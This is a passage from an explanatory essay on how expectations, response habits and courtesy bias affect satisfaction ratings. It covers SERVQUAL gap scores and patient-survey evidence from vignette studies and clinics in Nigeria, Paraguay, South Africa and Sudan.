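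Reports of expectations have a similar weakness if people give them after the service. In the third replication, people who had read the same reassuring release reported higher expectations if the photograph had shown a clean street. They seem to have adjusted their expectations to fit what they had just seen. Schiebler's averages fit this explanation. Expectations and satisfaction correlated at 0.40 in surveys that asked about both together after the purchase, and at 0.27 in surveys that asked about expectations beforehand.

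### One paragraph and years of poor service

Grace's low expectations come from every clinic she has known. Participants in the Hometown experiments got theirs from a short statement about a fictional city, which they rated minutes later. Their expectations were easy to change because they knew almost nothing else about the city. Expectations of real services may be harder to change. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu cite a field experiment and a survey experiment by Andersen and Hjortskov (2016), who found that telling people about budget cuts did not change how well they expected services to perform.

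Long experience could make assimilation stronger. Schiebler suggests that people are more confident in expectations based on their own experience, so they are more reluctant to admit that a service differed from them. Expectations and satisfaction correlated at 0.34 in his field studies and 0.19 in the laboratory. If he is right, years of poor care would lower Grace's rating of an ordinary visit more than a gloomy leaflet would. But the comparison is weak evidence, because choice of provider could produce the same difference.

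Long experience could also strengthen contrast, because it can change more than what people predict. Someone who reads that Hometown's streets will be dirty still knows what a clean street looks like and probably thinks residents deserve one. Grace may never have seen a nurse take a careful history, and she may no longer think she is owed one. A press release that lowers only the predicted standard cannot show what happens when the deserved and ideal standards are also low. James's slight contrast effect involved a normative standard, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

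*A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction* (Favero, Walker and Zhang, 2025) surveyed 654 people in Hong Kong four times, over a longer period than an experimental session, and found that their attitudes about satisfaction were relatively stable. A rating may therefore depend partly on views formed well before a person's latest contact with a service. But the researchers did not assign people to better or worse service, so stable attitudes could reflect stable services, stable expectations or a habit of answering kindly. A closer test of Grace's case would assign people to months of good or poor service and then give everyone the same visit.

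### The size of the effect

In the replications by Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu, the same people received both treatments, so the effects of expectations and performance can be compared directly. Each percentage in the table is a share of the variation in satisfaction that the other treatment does not account for. These shares make a small effect look even smaller, because they depend on the square of the difference between groups. The last column therefore compares the effects in points, dividing the change in satisfaction due to the press release by the change due to the photograph. This ratio can be calculated from the test statistics if the groups were of equal size.

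| Study | Share due to performance | Share due to expectations | Expectation effect ÷ performance effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 11.6% | 1.4% | 0.33 |
| Stronger wording and photographs | 68.2% | 4.7% | 0.15 |
| Press release after photograph | 16.6% | 14.9% | 0.94 |

The first two studies are more relevant to people who bring an expectation to a service. In these studies, the expectation effect was between about a seventh and a third of the performance effect. The ratio depends on the treatments, and it fell in the second study mainly because the photographs were so different. Schiebler's pooled correlations also point to a small expectation effect. Expectations accounted for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction in experiments, while perceived performance accounted for about 42% across studies of all designs. The 42% is probably somewhat inflated because people rated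 performance and satisfaction in the same mood.

An effect of expectations a third as large as that of performance can still matter when services are similar. With the original wording, a city with worse streets could be rated above another if its residents expected more and the two cities' streets differed by less than a third as much as those in the photographs.

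## Service-quality questionnaires: subtracting expectations or leaving them out

Companies can ask customers to rate a service's performance alone, or to rate their expectations as well. A performance-only score is the performance rating itself, while a gap score is the performance rating minus the expectation rating. Marketing researchers have argued since the late 1980s about which approach is better.

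The two can rank the same customers in opposite orders:

| Customer | Expected | Got | Gap score | Performance-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| Second | 7 | 6 | −1 | 6 |

The first customer was better served according to the gap score, but the second was better served according to the performance-only score. The second customer expected a 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, so her gap can't be above zero. Even perfect service would give her a lower gap score than someone who expected a 3 and got a 4.

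Subtracting expectations matters only for some comparisons. If one customer rates two banks against the same expectation, subtracting it lowers both scores equally and the better-rated bank stays ahead. The order can change when different people rate different banks, or when a company compares features of its service that customers hold to different standards.

### SERVQUAL

The best-known gap score is SERVQUAL, which grew out of interviews with 12 groups of customers of banks, credit-card companies, stockbrokers and repair firms. Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry defined service quality in *A Conceptual Model of Service Quality and Its Implications for Future Research* (1985) as the gap between what customers think a firm should offer and what they perceive it to provide. They turned this definition into a questionnaire in *SERVQUAL* (1988).

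Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry began their SERVQUAL questionnaire with 97 features of a service. They wrote two statements about each, one about what customers expect and one about how the firm performs. After trying these on 200 people in a shopping mall, they dropped pairs whose scores correlated weakly with others on the same subject. They tested the remaining 34 pairs on customers of four firms and kept 22, in five groups that they called dimensions.

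| Dimension | Pairs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tangibles | 4 | Premises, equipment and the appearance of staff |
| Reliability | 5 | Providing the promised service dependably and accurately |
| Responsiveness | 4 | Willingness to help, and promptness |
| Assurance | 4 | Staff's knowledge and courtesy, and whether they inspire trust |
| Empathy | 5 | Caring, individual attention |

A customer first marks her agreement, from 1 to 7, with 22 statements about firms of a certain kind, such as that they should keep accurate records. She then does the same for 22 matching statements about one particular firm. The score for each pair is

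Q = P − E

where P is her performance rating and E her expectation rating. Q runs from −6 to +6, and averaging it gives a score for each dimension and for the whole service. Most expectation statements are about what firms should do, so E is closer to the deserved standard than to the predicted one.

Parasuraman and colleagues checked the gap scores against a separate question about the firm's overall quality. Customers who called their firm excellent had higher gap scores than those who called it good, who had higher scores than those who called it fair or poor. The five dimensions together explained between 27% and 52% of the variation in overall ratings, depending on the firm, and reliability mattered most in all four firms. But these results do not show that subtracting expectations helped, because a customer who rates a firm's performance highly will tend to have a high P − E even if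 E has nothing to do with her opinion of the firm.

They also suggested that a retail chain could use its stores' scores to help decide managers' pay. A manager whose customers had high standards could then earn less than a colleague who provided the same service to people who demanded little.

### SERVPERF and the test against overall ratings

In 1992, Joseph Cronin and Steven Taylor proposed a shorter questionnaire, SERVPERF, which kept SERVQUAL's 22 performance items and dropped the expectation items. They compared the two questionnaires among customers of banks, pest-control firms, dry cleaners and fast-food restaurants, and found that the performance-only scores explained overall quality ratings better.

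Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry, who developed SERVQUAL, later got a similar result in *Alternative Scales for Measuring Service Quality* (1994). They mailed questionnaires to 12,470 customers of four companies and received 3,069 replies. At each company, one randomly chosen group gave each feature three separate ratings from 1 to 9, for the minimum service they would accept, the service they desired and the service they perceived. Another group used a single answer to rate the service against what they desired. The table shows how much of the variation in overall quality ratings each kind of score explained.

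| Company | Performance only | Performance minus desired | Performance minus minimum | Direct comparison with desired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer manufacturer | 74% | 51% | 30% | 60% |
| Retail chain | 73% | 55% | 37% | 64% |
| Auto insurer | 72% | 54% | 24% | 63% |
| Life insurer | 86% | 60% | 41% | 58% |

The first three columns of percentages come from the same people's answers, so differences between groups of customers cannot explain why subtraction did worse. If customers judged quality by the full difference between what they perceived and what they desired, the second column should have had the highest percentages.

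The score equation suggests why gap scores can disagree with overall ratings. Without assimilation, an overall rating gives perceived quality a weight of α + β and the expectation a weight of −β. A gap score gives them weights of 1 and −1, which are in the same proportion only if α is zero. When α is large, the gap score depends on expectations much more than the overall rating does, so the two agree less.

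However, part of the advantage of performance-only scores may come from how people use scales. A customer who habitually ticks high numbers will do so for both the performance items and overall quality, which makes the two agree. If she also ticks high numbers for the expectation items, subtraction removes the habit from her gap score but not from her overall rating. The gap score would then predict the overall rating less well, even though subtraction had removed something unrelated to the service.

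So the better predictor of overall ratings isn't necessarily the better measure of q. Testing against q would require an independent record of the service, such as how often the repair firm's work failed.

### The reliability of a difference

Critics of SERVQUAL also objected to difference scores on statistical grounds. A score's reliability (not the SERVQUAL dimension of that name) is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than noise, so a reliability of 0.8 means that one-fifth of the variation is noise.

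Subtracting one rating from another adds their noise together but cancels much of what they have in common. If the two ratings vary equally, the reliability of their difference is

(mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If performance and expectation ratings each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

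If each rating has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is noise, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. The noise in the two ratings is independent, so it adds up to 0.4. This is half the variance of the difference, which is where the 0.5 comes from.

In practice the problem was milder. Parasuraman and colleagues calculated the reliability of the gaps in their 1994 study with a formula that allows for unequal variances. Of 20 values, one for each dimension at each company, 18 were above 0.80, and the lowest was 0.65. The equal-variance formula gives a similar 0.83 when each rating has a reliability of 0.9 and the two ratings correlate at only 0.4. Noise therefore probably explains only a small part of the drop from 74% to 51% at the computer manufacturer.

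A reliable gap score can still be a poor measure of service. If performance and expectation ratings vary equally, the gap correlates as strongly with expectations as with performance, but negatively. For example, if the two ratings have a correlation of 0.6, the gap's correlation is 0.45 with performance and −0.45 with expectations. Someone looking at the gap alone would learn as much about how demanding a customer is as about how well she thinks the firm performed. If nearly all customers demand close to the maximum, expectations vary less and the gap follows performance more closely.

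### What the expectation items mean

Subtraction also assumes that everyone understands the expectation items the same way. Teas (1993), in *Consumer Expectations and the Measurement of Perceived Service Quality*, found preliminary evidence that the expectations in gap scores may not be distinct from other kinds of expectation that marketing researchers study, and argued that this undermines the scores.

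The wording of the 1988 questionnaire gives some reason for his concern. One statement is that firms should be dependable, which concerns what customers deserve. Another is that it is "not realistic" to expect prompt service, which is closer to a prediction. A third is that it is "okay" if staff are too busy to respond promptly, which concerns what customers will tolerate. Grace could think patients deserve prompt attention and also agree, from experience, that expecting it is unrealistic. After reverse scoring, her agreement counts as a low expectation, so a slow clinic gets a better gap score.

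Two people may answer the same expectation question with different standards in mind. Suppose two customers both rate a firm's performance as 5. One rates her expectation as 7 because she is thinking of an ideal firm, and the other rates hers as 5 because she is thinking of what firms can reasonably manage. Their gaps are −2 and 0, even though they may agree about the firm and about what would be ideal or reasonable.

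Parasuraman and colleagues tried to make the standard clearer in 1994 by defining the minimum and desired levels of service and asking about each separately. Most people could distinguish the two when they rated them directly, but they did worse when they had to compare the service with each level in a single answer. Depending on the company, about 9% to 18% of them made at least one logical error, such as rating the service higher against the level they desired than against the minimum they would accept.

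The direct comparisons also made the service look better. Customers of the retail chain who compared its reliability with what they desired rated it 5.6 on average, where 5 meant that the two were equal. Among those who rated desired and perceived service separately, perceived reliability was 1.6 points below desired. The first group seems to have got more than it desired and the second less, although customers received their questionnaires at random. This fits Schiebler's suspicion that reported disconfirmation partly measures liking.

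### Gaps as a guide to what needs fixing

The developers of SERVQUAL accepted in 1994 that performance-only scores better predicted overall quality. They defended expectation ratings mainly because managers need them to find out where a service falls short. In their study, customers of the computer manufacturer rated its performance on tangibles and reliability equally, at an average of 7.5 out of 9, but the level they desired was about 7.4 for tangibles and 8.5 for reliability. A manager with only the performance ratings might spend equally on smarter offices and on keeping promises, even though only reliability fell short of what customers wanted.

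Elliott, who compared the two questionnaires from the point of view of marketing managers, also concluded that SERVQUAL may have more diagnostic value. The argument is strongest when the same customers rate several features of one service, because their expectation ratings then partly measure how much each feature matters to them. Customers' answering habits affect their ratings of every feature, so these habits largely cancel out when the features are compared.

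Subtracting expectations works less well when customers don't know what good service includes. If no nurse has ever measured Grace's blood pressure before changing her medicine, she might rate both her expectation of that check and the clinic's performance on it at 2. The gap is zero, so the clinic would see no problem. Ruth might also rate the clinic's performance at 2 but expect a 7, which gives a gap of −5. If most patients were like Grace, the clinic's most serious fault would rank near the bottom of its list of problems.

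When a company compares groups of customers, a small gap between expectations and perceived performance may mean that a group gets good service or that it has learned to expect little. The company can use the separate ratings to tell these apart, at least when people perceive the service correctly, because performance ratings are high in the first case and low in the second. It can't do this if it has kept only the difference between the ratings.

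Performance-only scores had a clear lead at the four companies, but they do not have one in the wider literature. *The validity of the SERVQUAL and SERVPERF scales* (Carrillat, Jaramillo and Mulki, 2007) pooled 42 estimates from 17 studies and found that the two questionnaires predicted overall service quality equally well. Carrillat and colleagues therefore recommend SERVQUAL for diagnosis and SERVPERF where a short questionnaire matters more, and note that SERVQUAL needs more adaptation to the particular service.

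Two scores can have the same correlation with overall ratings and still rank particular customers in opposite orders, as with the customers who expected a 3 and a 7. So anyone using the scores to compare groups with different expectations still has to decide which order is right.

### Comparisons that customers make silently

People can still judge service against their expectations when a questionnaire leaves out the expectation items. One of SERVQUAL's performance items is whether customers receive prompt service. Someone used to waiting three hours may rate a one-hour wait as prompt, while someone used to ten minutes will not. Words such as "dependable" and "up-to-date" also let customers apply their own standards.

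If customers make this comparison, a performance rating already contains a gap. Take the customers who expected a 3 and a 7, and suppose that they perceive the service as a 4 and a 6. With α and β both set to 0.5 and no assimilation or reporting shift, their answers to a performance item would be:

- First customer: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 2.5
- Second customer: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 2.5

The performance-only scores are equal, although the second customer perceived the service as two points better than the first did. Subtracting the expectations increases the error, because it counts them a second time and gives scores of −0.5 and −4.5. A researcher would have to add half of each expectation back to the performance-only scores to recover the customers' perceptions, which are 4 and 6.

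Adding is the right correction only if contrast is stronger than assimilation. If expectations pull ratings towards themselves, as they seemed to in the replications of the Hometown experiment, a high expectation inflates the performance rating and the researcher should subtract something, though probably well under the full point that SERVQUAL subtracts, because expectations mattered much less than performance in the first two replications. Beliefs about what firms should do, which SERVQUAL measures, could have a different effect.

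Researchers can instead measure each person's standard by having everyone rate the same fictional case, known as an anchoring vignette. They can also write questions that depend less on that standard. Grace's rating of a nurse's thoroughness depends on what she is used to, but she can say whether the nurse measured her blood pressure without judging how good that was.

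## Patient surveys set against the quality of care

When everyone rates the same vignette, differences between their ratings must come from the raters. The two large health surveys that used vignettes this way differ on how many people approve of poor care.

In August and September 2017, Roder-DeWan and colleagues invited internet users to take a short survey when they entered the address of a site that did not exist or had expired. All respondents rated Grace's visit, and 53% called it good or better.

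The 18-country study by Lewis and colleagues used the People's Voice Survey, which interviewers conducted mostly by telephone in 2022 and 2023. They also visited rural households in Kenya and Ethiopia, where fewer people own phones, while people in South Korea, the UK and the USA answered online. *Measuring people's views on health system performance* (Lewis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) explains that the survey's developers tested the questions in 11 countries by asking people how they understood them. In the 18-country study, 16.1% of people rated the poor visit fair or better.

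### Why the figures differ

With the older survey's cut-off of "good" or better, the later figure falls to 7.7%, so the gap is even wider than it looks.

Seven countries took part in both surveys, so the choice of countries does not explain the gap. A second paper from the 2017 survey, *Level of confidence in and endorsement of the health system* (Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues, 2020), reports that 55% of Indian respondents rated the poor visit good or better. In the later survey, only 31.2% of Indians rated the poor visit even fair or better.

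Careless answers probably account for part of the gap. Only 31% of the people who began the internet survey answered all the questions that the 2019 paper needed, and 53% of that group rated the poor visit good or better. The 2020 paper covers the 13,849 people who finished the whole survey, and 49% of them rated it that highly. The difference implies that about two-thirds of the roughly 4,000 people who dropped out in between rated the visit good or better, not far from the 60% that random choice would give. This calculation is rough because the researchers weighted each sample separately. People with little education may also have been more likely to drop out.

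Some respondents may also have given positive answers to everything. In the 2017 survey, people who called their own health excellent had 5.2 times the odds of rating the poor visit favourably, compared with people who called their health poor. In the later survey, the figure was 1.4. The questions about health and the visit offered the same five answers, from "poor" to "excellent", so a habit of choosing positive answers would produce this link, but random clicking would not.

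The wording of a vignette also affects how people rate it. The nurse in the 2017 vignette greeted the patient and introduced herself, so anyone who values courtesy had a reason to give her some credit. Lewis and colleagues left courtesy, respect and waiting times out of their vignettes and described only clinical work, such as taking a history and giving advice. They considered "poor" the only appropriate rating for the poor visit.

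The later survey deserves more weight as an estimate of how many people will approve of a visit with few good points, because its samples represent whole populations better and its answers show fewer signs of inattention. But many real visits resemble the one in the 2017 vignette, with pleasant staff and missing clinical steps, and more than 7.7% of patients might approve of those.

Respondents to the later survey were also more often harsh than lenient. About 30% rated the adequate visit only poor or fair, nearly twice the share who rated the poor visit fair or better. Lewis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the harsh ratings. The description didn't mention courtesy, so people may have imagined a perfunctory doctor. The doctor also prescribed no medicine, which many patients take as a sign that a visit achieved little.

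### Who was lenient

The table compares the odds of a favourable rating between pairs of groups, after accounting for the other characteristics the researchers measured. A value of 2 means the group named first had twice the odds of the second. A favourable rating of the poor visit means "good" or better in 2017 and "fair" or better in the later survey. For the adequate visit, it means "very good" or "excellent".

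| Groups compared | Poor visit, 2017 | Poor visit, 2022–23 | Adequate visit, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No schooling / higher education | 2.22 | 1.52 | 1.15 |
| Lowest / highest income | not asked | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Men / women | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.17 |
| Excellent / poor self-rated health | 5.19 | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| Rated the government's handling of COVID-19 excellent / poor | not asked | 2.38 | 2.63 |
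| Waited an hour or more at last visit / less | not asked | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Not activated / activated patients | not asked | 1.10 | 0.87 |

Someone who is consistently lenient should rate both visits generously. People in excellent health and people who admired their government's response to the pandemic fit this pattern. Their answers could reflect low expectations, trust in institutions or a habit of answering positively.

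The pattern differs for income. The poorest respondents rated the visit with poor care higher than the richest did, but not the visit with adequate care. Low expectations alone should have raised their ratings of both visits. They seem instead to have seen less difference between the two, which looks more like misjudgement. The pattern for education is similar but less certain, because the 1.15 for the adequate visit could be due to chance.

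Activated patients were very confident that they could raise concerns with their doctor and that they were responsible for managing their own health. They rated the poor visit slightly lower and the adequate one higher, so they seem better at telling the visits apart. The difference for the poor visit is barely larger than chance would produce, but activation was the only characteristic associated with better judgement of both visits.

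The 5.7% of respondents who rated both visits generously give a rough idea of how much indiscriminate approval could inflate a survey. If they all approved of every visit, they would add at most 5.7 percentage points to the share of satisfied patients. Courtesy could add more when patients rate their own nurses.

People who are lenient about a fictional visit also tend to think better of real services. Roder-DeWan and colleagues (2020) studied people who had visited a health facility in the past year. Those who rated the fictional poor visit good or better had about twice the odds of being very confident that they could get effective treatment if they fell seriously ill, after adjusting for how they rated their own last visit.

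### South Korea and health spending

South Koreans were by far the most lenient respondents in the later survey. Their odds of rating the poor visit fair or better were more than six times those of Ethiopians, after accounting for age, income, health and the other characteristics. Lewis and colleagues suggest that quick visits centred on medicine may suit many South Koreans. The online format alone does not explain the result, because British respondents also answered online and were the least lenient.

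*User-reported quality of care* (Lewis, Kassa and colleagues, 2023) analysed 14 countries from the same survey. Only 29% of South Koreans rated their last visit very good or excellent, compared with 71% of people in the UK. If low standards inflate ratings, South Korea should have had the higher figure.

Many South Koreans may avoid the ends of a rating scale. Someone who does this might call a poor visit "fair" and a very good one "good", and so count as lenient in one study and dissatisfied in the other. South Koreans may also forgive missing clinical steps but resent being rushed. Only 20% rated the length of their last visit highly and only 19% the waiting time, and the vignettes didn't cover either.

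Health spending is a poor predictor of which populations are lenient. Across the 18 countries, spending per person had a correlation of only −0.15 with the share of lenient respondents. Without South Korea and the USA, the correlation was −0.53, which would fit with people in richer systems having higher standards, but it depends on excluding two of only 18 countries. In the 2017 survey, Roder-DeWan and colleagues found no clear pattern between leniency and national income or health system performance.

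### Ratings of real clinics in Nigeria and Paraguay

Vignettes show what standards people hold, but not whether people rate real clinics higher when the care is better. To test that, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from patients.

*Health-care quality and information failure* (Evans and Welander Tärneberg, 2018) compares patient surveys with the quality of care in Nigeria. More than 90% of patients agreed with any positive statement about their visit. The World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them*, also by Evans, adds that missing drugs, broken electricity supplies and a lack of equipment did not noticeably lower satisfaction.

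Patients were, however, more satisfied at facilities whose health workers were better at diagnosing hypothetical cases. Evans and Welander Tärneberg found no such link with the state of the building or with whether patients received a prescription. Patients did not see how the workers did on these cases, so they must have noticed something that goes with competence, perhaps the questions a nurse asked. But the differences in satisfaction were small. When nearly everyone agrees with every statement, even a much better clinic can score only a few points higher.

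Low standards alone are unlikely to explain such high agreement. In the 18-country survey, most people in every country rated the poor visit "poor", and Nigerians were not clearly more lenient towards it than Ethiopians. But Nigerians were the most generous towards the adequate visit, with 60% rating it very good or excellent. This generosity could explain high scores for adequate clinics, but it explains high scores for bad ones less well. Positively worded statements and interviewing patients at the clinic probably also raised agreement.

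For *Patient satisfaction, doctor effort, and interview location*, Das and Sohnesen observed 2,271 consultations with 292 doctors in Paraguay and interviewed the patients as they left. They measured a doctor's effort by the time spent, the questions asked and the examinations performed. Patients who received more effort were more satisfied, even after the researchers controlled for observable characteristics of doctors and patients.

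Doctors who work harder on average have more satisfied patients, but this link disappeared among patients of the same doctor. If a doctor spends 12 minutes with one patient and 6 minutes with the next, the two would be about equally satisfied. Evans suggests that some other quality of the doctor, such as a sunny personality, may produce the satisfaction.

A strong contrast effect would produce the opposite pattern. Patients who know their doctor works hard should expect more of her, which should shrink the differences in satisfaction between doctors. Extra effort from a doctor who usually does little should pleasantly surprise her patients, so effort should affect satisfaction most among patients of the same doctor.

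But doctors may spend longer with sicker patients, who tend to be less satisfied, and this could hide a real benefit of effort. The study also had only about eight patients per doctor, so chance could obscure a modest effect. And the prediction about contrast fails if most patients had never met their doctor before.

### Low ratings from people with poor care

In the 14-country study, the weakest health systems mostly did not receive flattering scores, although they should have if deprivation usually raised ratings. The share of people who rated their last visit very good or excellent tended to rise with national health spending, and ranged from 25% in Laos to 74% in the USA. *Population assessment of health system performance in 16 countries*, also from the People's Voice Survey, reports fewer very good experiences in low-income countries.

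The cut-off for a high rating affects how satisfied people in poorer countries seem. In the 2017 internet survey, which counted "good" as a high rating, 73% of recent patients rated their own last visit highly, and in Ghana 91% did. Researchers will find satisfied patients almost everywhere if they treat "good" as praise, but far fewer if they treat it as a polite default.

Ratings may also depend on conditions outside the clinic. According to Lewis and colleagues, an earlier analysis of European data by Bleich and colleagues found that satisfaction depended more on wider social factors than on patients' experience of care. The 14-country study reached a different conclusion about how likely people were to recommend the facility they had visited.

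People's ratings of particular aspects of the visit, such as the doctor's skill and respect, accounted for about 46% of the variation in their recommendations in countries with high health spending, about 25% in countries with medium spending and 7% in those with low spending. These percentages are calculated from the share of variation the whole analysis explained and the portion of that share due to the visit.

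People probably think more about their visit when asked about a particular facility than when asked about health care in general. But the same person gave both sets of answers, so a good mood could raise both even if the care was no better. The low figure in poorer countries also has several possible explanations. Lewis and colleagues point out that patients there may have few good facilities to choose from, and people with only one clinic nearby may recommend it whatever they thought of the visit.

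#### Public and private care in South Africa

In South Africa, poorer and black households were less satisfied with their healthcare, mostly because they used different providers. Jacobsen and Hasumi (2014), in *Satisfaction with healthcare services in South Africa*, analysed a 2010 national survey of 22,959 households. Overall, 87% of black respondents and 96% of white respondents were somewhat or very satisfied with their last visit. The table breaks down satisfaction by income and type of provider.

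| Monthly household income | Public provider | Private provider | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,499 rand | 85.3% | 96.1% | 86.3% |
| 2,500–4,999 rand | 84.2% | 97.2% | 86.6% |
| 5,000–7,999 rand | 82.8% | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| 8,000 rand or more | 82.1% | 97.8% | 94.0% |

Satisfaction rises with income in the last column because users of private care were 12.7 points more satisfied than users of public care, and 76% of the richest households used private providers, compared with 9% of the poorest. Among users of public care, satisfaction falls slightly with income, and the poorest were 3.2 points more satisfied than the richest. Low expectations would produce this difference if both groups received the same care.

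The three-point difference is modest evidence for low expectations. Part of it may be due to chance, or to richer and poorer households using different public clinics. Better service may not fully explain the advantage of private care, because most private patients had paid, and people who have paid for something may be reluctant to admit that it disappointed them.

The gap in satisfaction between black and white respondents also depends on the cut-off. After accounting for provider and income, the two groups were about equally likely to be at least somewhat satisfied, but white respondents had 1.38 times the odds of being very satisfied.

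#### Displaced patients in Sudan

War can lower the quality of care faster than people lower their expectations. In *Their voices matter*, Elsharif, Altahir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 799 inpatients at three public hospitals in Sudan's White Nile state in September and October 2023. The fighting had not reached the state, but displaced people and supply shortages were straining its hospitals. Only 19.5% of patients gave their hospital the top rating of 5, and another 31.7% gave it a 4.

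Yet 82.4% would recommend the hospital to family and friends. Elsharif and colleagues see this contrast as a possible sign of low expectations. But a patient can think a hospital mediocre and still recommend it because the alternatives are worse or too far away. Rabak Teaching Hospital received the lowest ratings of the three hospitals, and 93.4% of its patients would recommend it.

Comparing residents with displaced people gives better evidence about expectations, because both groups used the same hospitals. Most of the displaced patients came from Khartoum, where services had been better before the war. Among displaced patients, 71.5% would recommend the hospital, compared with 85.2% of residents. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for education, gender, hospital and ward.

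This fits the idea that people who remember better care judge the same hospital more harshly. It is not conclusive, because displaced patients may have received worse treatment or had more trouble paying for it. Their overall ratings were also lower than residents', but this difference could be due to chance.

Patients on their first visit to a hospital also had lower odds of rating it 4 or 5 than returning patients. Elsharif and colleagues suggest that the returning patients had become used to poor care. Alternatively, patients who disliked the hospital may have gone elsewhere the next time, leaving the more satisfied ones to return.

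### When deprivation raises a rating

Deprivation can reduce both the quality people receive and the quality they expect. These changes affect ratings in opposite directions, and the score equation gives a condition that determines which effect is larger.

Suppose that people perceive quality correctly and that assimilation and reporting shifts play no part. Let Δq be the amount by which the service of a better-off group exceeds that of a deprived group, and let Δe be the difference in their expectations. The deprived group gives higher ratings only when

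βΔe > (α + β)Δq

Once each group has adapted to its own service, the gap in expectations (Δe) equals the gap in quality (Δq), and the deprived group gives lower ratings whenever α is above zero. For the deprived group to give higher ratings, Δe must be more than 1 + α/β times Δq, or twice Δq if the weights are equal. If Ruth's clinic provides a 7 and she expects a 7, while Grace's provides a 4, Grace would have to expect less than a 1 to give the higher rating. Assimilation would make a higher rating from Grace even less likely.

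The South African results fit this condition. Poorer households were less satisfied overall because more of them used public care, but they were slightly more satisfied than richer households that used the same kind of provider. In vignette surveys, everyone rates the same visit, so the difference in quality, Δq, is zero and even a small difference in expectations can affect the ratings. A researcher who finds that deprived people rate vignettes leniently therefore cannot infer that they will rate their own, worse service more highly than others rate theirs.

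Discrimination by health staff had this double effect in the 2017 survey. People who had experienced it gave higher ratings to a stranger's poor visit, but their odds of being very confident in their own health system were a third lower. People can expect little of health staff in general and still know when staff have treated them badly.

In the 14-country study, the relationship of education and income to ratings also varied by country. Where overall ratings were high, richer and better-educated people tended to rate their last visit more highly. Where overall ratings were low, poorer and less educated people tended to give higher ratings, though the differences were smaller. Perhaps money buys much better care in the countries with high ratings, while nearly everyone gets poor care in the countries with low ratings, so the ratings there reflect differences in expectations. The study did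 not measure care independently, so this explanation remains untested.

Satisfaction also depends on how recently patients' access to good care changed. The displaced patients from Khartoum had lost access to better hospitals within the previous few months, and they were harder to please than residents who had long depended on the local ones. When a poor service improves, patients may be easier to please for a while because their expectations take time to rise.

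## Experiments on politeness, deference and fear in answers

Patients may rate a clinic highly because a positive answer seems polite, safe or easy. Researchers can isolate this reporting shift (c in the score equation) by keeping the service the same and changing only the question, where it is asked or who asks it.

### Agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out

Nigerian patients agree with almost any positive statement about their clinic. In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues tested whether patients would reject the opposite statement just as often. Interviewers asked more than 2,200 patients leaving 80 primary health centres in 2014 and 2015 whether they agreed or disagreed with 11 statements. Software on the interviewer's tablet randomly assigned each patient positive statements ("This health facility is clean"), negative ones ("This health facility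 is dirty") or a mixture.

A favourable answer means agreeing with a positive statement or disagreeing with a negative one. Answers were favourable 95% of the time with positive wording and about 87% of the time with negative wording. The table shows the items where this share changed most and some where it hardly changed.

| Subject of the statement | Favourable with positive wording | Change with negative wording (points) |
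|---|---|---|
| Laboratory fees | 88.6% | −18.9 |
| Medicine fees | 89.2% | −11.6 |
| Privacy | 88.8% | −11.1 |
| Time with staff | 96.5% | −10.9 |
| Trust in treatment decisions | 98.8% | −10.2 |
| Cleanliness | 93.0% | −5.3 |
| Courtesy and respect | 98.6% | −2.5 |
| Registration fees | 94.2% | −2.0 |

The figure for laboratory fees comes from only 178 patients, and the small drop for registration fees could be due to chance.

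Dunsch and colleagues attribute the drop to agreement bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. They conclude that high reported satisfaction probably overstates the quality of care. But agreement bias explains little of the 95%. Suppose a share a of patients agree with everything, and a share t of the others are satisfied. The favourable shares are then

- with positive wording: a + (1 − a)t
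- with negative wording: (1 − a)t

The difference between them is a, the share of people who agreed with everything, which is about 7.5%. Dividing the 87.4% who answered favourably to negative wording by the remaining 92.5% gives t = 94.5%, almost the same as the original figure. Even if everyone who agreed with everything was dissatisfied, 87% would still have rejected the criticisms. Most of the approval must therefore come from low standards, politeness or decent care.

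Reversing the wording does not remove the effect of politeness, because a polite patient will agree that the staff are respectful and also deny that they are rude. This may be why answers to the item on respect changed so little, though the staff may simply have been respectful.

Negative statements drew fewer favourable answers than positive statements on their own, by 6.7 points in an all-negative set and 12.4 points in a mixed set. Some patients given the mixed set may have got used to agreeing and missed the change from positive to negative. Positive statements scored about the same in a mixed set as on their own. The mixed questionnaires that the World Bank article recommends would therefore lower a clinic's average without making each answer more accurate. However, the researchers used the mixed set only in the first three of eight monthly rounds, so timing may explain part of the difference.

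The effect of wording was similar for men and women and for richer and poorer patients. Less educated patients shifted by 7.6 points and more educated ones by 5.2, but this difference was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance. Agreement bias therefore probably does little harm to comparisons between groups who heard the same statements, though it does more to comparisons between surveys with different wording.

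### At the clinic door and at home

Many surveys interview patients as they leave, when staff may be within earshot. In *How reliable are surveys of client satisfaction with healthcare services?*, Glick (2009) compared answers to identical questions from exit interviews at health centres in Madagascar and from a household survey there. The exit interviews showed much higher satisfaction on subjective matters, such as how staff treated patients and how good the consultation was, but not on more factual questions about the condition of the building and its supplies.

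Courtesy bias would produce this pattern, because patients can more easily be generous about a nurse's manner than about whether the clinic had any medicine. But Glick notes that staff may change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. On the day of an exit survey, nurses can be kinder and more thorough, but they cannot repair the building or restock the medicine, so a real improvement in care that day would also raise only the answers about staff. The comparison shows that exit interviews give a more favourable picture of ordinary care, but not how much of the difference is due to politeness.

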